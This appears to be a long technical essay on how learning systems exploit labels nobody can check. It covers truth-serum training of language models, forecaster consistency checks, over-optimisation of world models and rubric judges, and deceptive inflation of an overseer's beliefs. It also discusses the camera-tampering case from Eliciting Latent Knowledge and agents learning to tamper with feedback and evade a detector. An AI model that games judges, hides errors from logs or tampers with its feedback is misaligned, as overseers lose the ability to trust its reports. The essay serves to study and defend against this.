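Suppose 30% of a large group of reviewers say that a command is dangerous. Those reviewers predict that 40% of the group will say so, and the others predict 15%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 20%, so the answer "dangerous" scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.40, on the first part. "Safe" was less common than predicted and scores −0.09. The reviewers who said "dangerous" therefore earn more for their answer, even though they are in the minority.

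The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs. Each person's evidence must be independent of the others' once the true distribution of answers is fixed, and different evidence must lead to different predictions about the group. The method elicits people's beliefs, which may be false.

If everyone gives the same answer and predicts this with certainty, the score is log(1/1) = 0. In a large group, people can't raise the average of the first part above its value under honesty by agreeing on a rule for answering, but the average is just as high if everyone reports the opposite of what they believe.

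### Tests on language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train SmolLM3, a small open model, not to change its answers to please users. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question and treated each one as a separate respondent, so training did not require knowing the correct answers. The share of answers that changed when a user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

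Mytsyk and colleagues also found uninformative agreement. When they removed the part of the score that rewards accurate predictions, the model began giving the same answer to everything, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Another model, Phi-3, collapsed in the same way even with the full score, so they used an earlier version, which they selected by looking at the correct answers. A unanimous group scores zero, but because all its members score the same, training doesn't push them back towards honesty. Three other models changed little on the true-or-false questions, and each configuration had only one training run.

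Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several models judge whether answers were correct. For each pair of judges, they recorded in a two-by-two table how often each combination of verdicts occurred. The reward is the product of the determinants of two such tables, from separate batches of questions. If two judges agree that four answers are correct and four are incorrect, and disagree once each way, the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If one judge always answers "correct", the determinant is zero. The paper reports accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods.

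In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), an "expert" model predicts one model's answer before and after reading another's. The second model scores well if its answer improves the prediction. With a 135-million-parameter expert, this score restored most of the accuracy an 8-billion-parameter model had lost from training on deceptive answers.

The choice of expert matters, though. In one test, the correlation between the scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues also found that deceptive answers could score higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive, though the scores were less vulnerable to this with a much smaller expert.

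All three studies used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy. They don't show whether the methods work for actions nobody took, where models may make the same mistakes about what would have happened.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that every model agrees on one wrong answer a "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect such an error.

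Adding more models may help little if their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, averaging n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to averaging about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of more capable models are more strongly correlated.

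### Forecasts that contradict each other

An overseer can also check a forecaster's answers for consistency with one another, without taking the action. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that one of the forty branches holds wanted work, and a 50% chance that deletion would permanently destroy that work if it exists. The chance of both must then be 20%. If the model's direct forecast of both is 35%, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

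*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks of this kind. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. The paper measures each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

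They then compared the checks with accuracy on questions whose answers later became known. The conditional check, which the branch example uses, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.69 to 0.92, depending on the questions and the measure. For the check on opposites, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. For all the checks together, it was 0.49 to 0.85, somewhat better than the 0.38 and 0.55 for a general knowledge test. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The study also compared only a limited set of models.

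Consistency alone doesn't make a forecast right. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions on some checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers "50%" to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording. But it fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second event given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. An overseer should therefore use several kinds of check. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another model look for the checks that the forecaster is most likely to fail.

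## How systems learn to exploit labels nobody can check

A judge can be right about most plans and still be wrong about most of the plans a system chooses. Planning and training both search for high scores, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so the search can favour errors without any intent to deceive. Disappointing results expose these errors when someone carries out the chosen plans, but the search can keep favouring them if the plans stay imaginary. The errors can come from the world model that predicts the outcome, the reward or judge model that scores it, or the person who looks at it.

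### The best-looking of a hundred plans

Suppose a planner imagines 100 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate of each plan's value adds an independent error with the same distribution, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws usually lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 3.5. Because values and errors vary equally, half of that estimate is error on average, and the plan's true value is about 1.8. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one favours plans whose errors are positive. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

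The planner still did better than by picking at random, and with errors like these a wider search would help even more. That changes if a few errors are much larger than any real difference between plans. Suppose one plan in a hundred triggers a fault in the simulator that gives it a rating of 10, although such plans are worth 0 on average:

| Plans compared | Rating of the best-looking plan, no fault | Its true value, no fault | True value of the chosen plan, with the fault |
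|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With the fault, a little searching helps and a lot of searching undoes the benefit. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

### Planning inside a flawed world model

A planner in a world model adjusts its actions towards higher predicted reward, which leads it to wherever the model overestimates the reward. This is known as *model exploitation*.

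*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real values. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, a world model is always exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. In every other case, some small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers its real value, so the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. The proof covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions, and it holds even among policies that are close to the best.

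The theorem doesn't show that training will find the pair, or that the difference will be large enough to matter, but the paper gives an exact limit on its size. Suppose the model's error per step is at most 0.001, measured by total variation as in the simulation lemma. With a discount of 0.9, values run from 0 to 10. If one policy scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in reality, the two margins can't both exceed about 0.09. With a discount of 0.99, values run from 0 to 100 and the limit is about 9. Looking ten times further ahead therefore raises the limit from about 1% of the range to 9%.

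Robot world models often overestimate success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful demonstrations, altered the actions from some point onwards, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one group of simulated tasks, a released world model gave a success-like score to about 80% of 484 confirmed failures. Its average scores for successes and failures were nearly the same, so the scores were little help in distinguishing them. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two other world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which makes bad policies look closer to good ones than they are.

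### Short runs and penalties for uncertainty

One early way to limit how far a policy can exploit the model's errors is to keep imagined runs short. MBPO, the method introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), starts each run from a real situation in the recorded data, lets the current policy act in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on the result. It also keeps collecting real data and retraining the model.

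On a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the imagined runs from 1 step to 15 during training. Using single steps throughout kept much of the benefit, runs of 200 steps did worse, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. The policy's predicted and real rewards stayed closely correlated, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found similarly small differences between predicted and real rewards on one balancing task, planning over a short horizon and replanning at every step. Exploitation is therefore avoidable in some settings. But a short run can't reveal a harm that appears after a hundred steps, and an overseer of dangerous actions may want to avoid collecting fresh real data.

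Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, assumed that no new data would be available. They subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a).

Here u is an upper limit on the model's error for action a in situation s. The method rests on a short argument:

1. The difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality is the sum, over the imagined run, of how much the model overrates each next situation, with suitable discounts.
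2. At each step, the overrating is at most c · u, where c depends on how large values can get.
3. If λ equals the discount times c, the penalty removes at least as much value as the model's errors could have added.

The penalised value is therefore never higher than the true value, and a policy that scores well under the penalty must really be good.

The argument holds only if u is an upper limit, and nobody knows how to guarantee one for a neural network. Yu and colleagues estimated u from the variance that the model predicts, so wrong predictions with low variance get almost no penalty. The full penalty can also be large. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts the method to real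 robots, treats λ as a setting to tune, which is more practical, but a smaller λ gives up the guarantee.

### Current remedies for robots

Newer systems combine these ideas with video world models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to predict how far a generated clip departs from what a real recording would show. If H is that prediction, a clip's reward R becomes

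(1 − α·H) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. On three groups of simulated tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the best rival method. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 in 40 attempts to 32.

The penalty has a weakness when training compares attempts within a group, as here and in World-Gymnast. Suppose that only one of eight attempts gets a reward, and that its success is false. Reducing its reward from 1 to 0.76 changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the original weight of about +2.5. If the group also contains a real success with a reward of 0.97, the real one gets a weight of about 1.9 and the false one 1.3, instead of 1.6 each. The penalty can thus shift training towards more believable successes, but it can't remove a false success that has no competition. (An overseer could discard such groups.)

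*WoVR* (2026) keeps the imagined runs short by starting some of them just before critical moments, especially those where the current policy fails. After a first round of training, it updates the world model with 1,000 real runs of the improved policy. Average success on four groups of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, while an older method that used the same number of real runs but never updated its model reached 50.9%. When Chen and colleagues reran *WoVR*'s method without the update, it averaged 60.9% on three of those groups, compared with about 81% for the original. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the update may not explain the whole gap.

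Other evidence favours updating the world model. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent learned to play games using a world model to compare its candidate actions. Late in training, the comparisons with the largest predicted differences were correct 88% to 93% of the time if the model kept learning, but only 53% to 64% if it stayed fixed. By then, the policy was reaching situations the fixed model had never learned about.

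Xu and colleagues instead trained the world model on their altered demonstrations, labelled with the real results. Each altered version keeps the same starting point and early actions, so the model has to learn which change causes the failure. This training separated good actions from bad ones much better than training on the same number of ordinary failed attempts. The share of failures that looked like successes fell to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. But in the run where that share was lowest, the share of real successes that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

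A low rate of false successes can also mean that a model labels almost everything a failure. On another group of tasks, the same world model overrated only 2.5% of failures but marked about 99% of successes as failures. Filters for imagined data need a similar check. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) advises developers to report how much imagined experience they accept, since a filter can be so strict that it discards useful runs or so loose that it admits situations the model can't predict.

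### Training against a judge model

An accurate world model doesn't help if the judge misreads its predictions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias depends on features of the answer, such as its length or whether it flatters the reader. Training raises the score, and over-optimisation sets in when the increase comes from the bias.

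The standard early measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

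d · (α − β·d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants for each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

Developers now often replace the reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of an allergic reaction". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On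 science questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A judge that overscored every answer by the same amount couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise the whole curve without changing its shape. But the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

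Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the model was learning at each stage of training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three members of a stronger panel rejected. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share grew from 39% to 65%. On science questions, it grew from 63% to 75%.

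Before training, the same judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. That agreement was measured on ordinary answers and was little guide to how accurately the judge would grade the answers the policy later learned to write.

A better judge helped a great deal. When the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Optimising against such a judge without limit still isn't safe, and judges that strong cost more to run. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in robotics, where the cheapest verdicts are the least informative about whether the task succeeded.

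Accurate grading can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Strong judges preferred the model trained with the better judge when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model when they compared them without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. This is a failure of valuation, so a more accurate judge would only train the model to satisfy the faulty rubric more precisely.

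Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random selection of roughly 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All answers to one question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable, but no trick is rewarded every time. On science questions, the drop from the peak score shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. That improvement is worthwhile for a one-line code change, but most of the decline remained.

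### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person who judges an agent's work usually sees a log or a summary and has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyzes how this affects training on human feedback. The paper generously assumes that the evaluator forms a belief about everything that might have happened, given what was visible, and bases the rating on that belief.

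Suppose an agent installs software and the overseer sees only the log. From experience, the overseer believes that 95% of runs with error-free logs succeed. One policy reports errors and succeeds in 80% of runs, while another leaves errors out of the log and succeeds in 70%.

| | True success | Overseer's average estimate | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors appear in the log | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.04 |
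| Errors left out | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.035 |

Training on the overseer's ratings favours the second policy. In general,

estimated value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

If training settles on a policy that isn't the best, its estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, but its true value is lower. The last two terms must make up the difference, so the trained policy must cause more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, which means giving up true value to reassure the overseer, for example by spending an hour on a detailed log that nobody needed.

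The theorem shows the form the failure takes, but not how often it happens. It assumes that the developer treats the ratings as if the overseer had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows what the overseer saw and believed can sometimes recover the true values, but in other cases several sets of values fit the same ratings.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested real people the same year in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, and detectors that had worked on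 models deliberately trained to deceive did not work on these.

The models are now old, and people with more time or better tools would probably have caught more of the errors. Later work supports both the finding and this qualification. In the RLHS study's simulated shop, customers' satisfaction rose as their purchases got worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, about a third of the wrong credits went to answers where the judge had filled in something the answer never stated, much as Lang's overseer fills in the missing part of the log. But with the stronger judge, scores on a separate medical benchmark improved until the end of training, while with the weaker judge they peaked and then lost a quarter of their gain.

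### A diamond on camera

The problem is harder when a system internally represents the truth but its labels depend only on appearances. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan, a person judges whether the predicted footage looks good, and a planner searches for plans that score well. The plans are too complicated for the person to follow, so the search might settle on one in which a thief takes the diamond and covers the lens with a picture of it still in place.

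The predictor may have had to represent the theft internally to predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a *reporter*, a component added to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can label its answers in cases they understand, but those labels fit a reporter that translates what the predictor represents just as well as one that gives the answer a person would conclude from the footage. The two differ only when the footage is misleading, and in those cases the person can't provide the right label.

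More labels of the same kind don't help, since both reporters get them all right. The report considers ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and for each one describes a situation in which training would still favour the wrong reporter. It looks for a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal.

Later experiments tested what works in less extreme cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on prompts where the models answered truthfully. On the untruthful prompts, the best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts,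 or 75% when the questions were harder than those in its training data. The models evidently still represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, is closer to the vault example. It provides several measurements of each outcome, and the task is to determine whether the outcome is real when all of them look good. The detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the paper's four datasets but still made mistakes. The researchers in both studies knew the truth because they had built the cases. A developer with only misleading footage could not measure whether a probe was working, and the failure of Wen and colleagues' detectors is a reason to be cautious about assuming that it was.

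### Judging one action and taking another

Besides exploiting a judge's mistakes, an agent might interfere with the feedback itself, for example by changing the file that stores its scores. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train an agent so that it gains nothing from such tampering, even if nobody notices it.

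At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks the overseer about the second. Training then makes the *second* action more or less likely, depending on the feedback. Suppose useful work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next:

| Action taken | Action judged | Feedback received |
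|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

In ordinary training, the action judged is always the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur and the system learns that tampering earns 10 and work earns 1. With independent draws and equal probabilities, all four rows are equally common. The average feedback is then 6 for work and 5 for tampering, the same difference of 1 as without corruption.

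The proof for the general case takes one line. If δ is the true approval of the judged action k and c is the corruption caused by the action taken, the average update is

E[(δ + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The two draws are independent, so the corruption separates into its own factor. The average of ∇log π(k) is always zero, so the corruption makes the updates noisier but doesn't push them in any direction.

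Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt it by moving them. They counted how often the feedback an agent received differed substantially from the true feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
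| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks, which could account for all the contact that remained under the better version of decoupled approval. Much of the improvement came from approval alone, which, as in MONA, gives the agent no reason to set up a later opportunity. Training an agent against the detector led to over-optimisation again, this time of a monitor. The detector had flagged 98% of episodes from a separate agent that tampered, but the agent trained against it learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46% of episodes.

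These results come from two training runs per method, and a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval. Decoupling protects the label from tampering by having the overseer judge an action that the agent usually didn't take. A real overseer would therefore usually have to imagine how that action would have turned out.

Decoupled approval does not correct for an overseer who is mistaken. If people approve of deleting the forty branches because they wrongly believe all of them are merged, the agent will still learn to delete them.

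The proof also fails if the corruption depends on which action the overseer is judging. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to questions about tampering. If the agent is equally likely to tamper or work, tampering averages 5 and work averages 1, so training favours tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering averages 10p, which is below 1 when p is less than 10%. Training would therefore discourage tampering in an agent that starts out below that threshold and encourage it in one that starts out above it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that an effect of this kind explains why the method worked in their 3D world, where the proof's assumption doesn't strictly hold, but they leave the question open.

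### Warning signs

**Scores rise only on cases that nobody checks.** Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 actions depend on outside services that the team can't copy. After training, a judge's approval rate rises from 50% to 80% for those 400 and stays at 50% for the rest. The agent may have become better at using outside services, or the judge may be easier to satisfy there. A random check of the other 600 can't show which explanation is right. The team would need another way to test at least some of the 400, such as a trial account with an outside service.

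**Simulated success diverges from real success.** A gap that widens during training suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the simulator's errors, while a constant gap may only mean that the simulator is too optimistic. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends testing a policy optimised in the simulator as well as fixed policies. Small tests will miss gradual drift, as with random checks of labels.

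**Judges disagree more about selected plans than about random ones.** In the example of 100 plans, the first judge gives the winner about 3.5 on average, while a second judge with separate errors of the same size would give it about 1.8. For a plan picked at random, their average scores would be the same. Some extra disagreement about winners is therefore normal, but it is worrying if it grows from one round of training to the next. If the judges share half of their error variance, the second would give the winner about 2.7, and comparing their scores would show only half of the first judge's overrating.

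**The model stops absorbing the rubric.** Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect this without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four training runs, the difference closely tracked the stronger panel's score (a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last step in every run, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no reason to stop.
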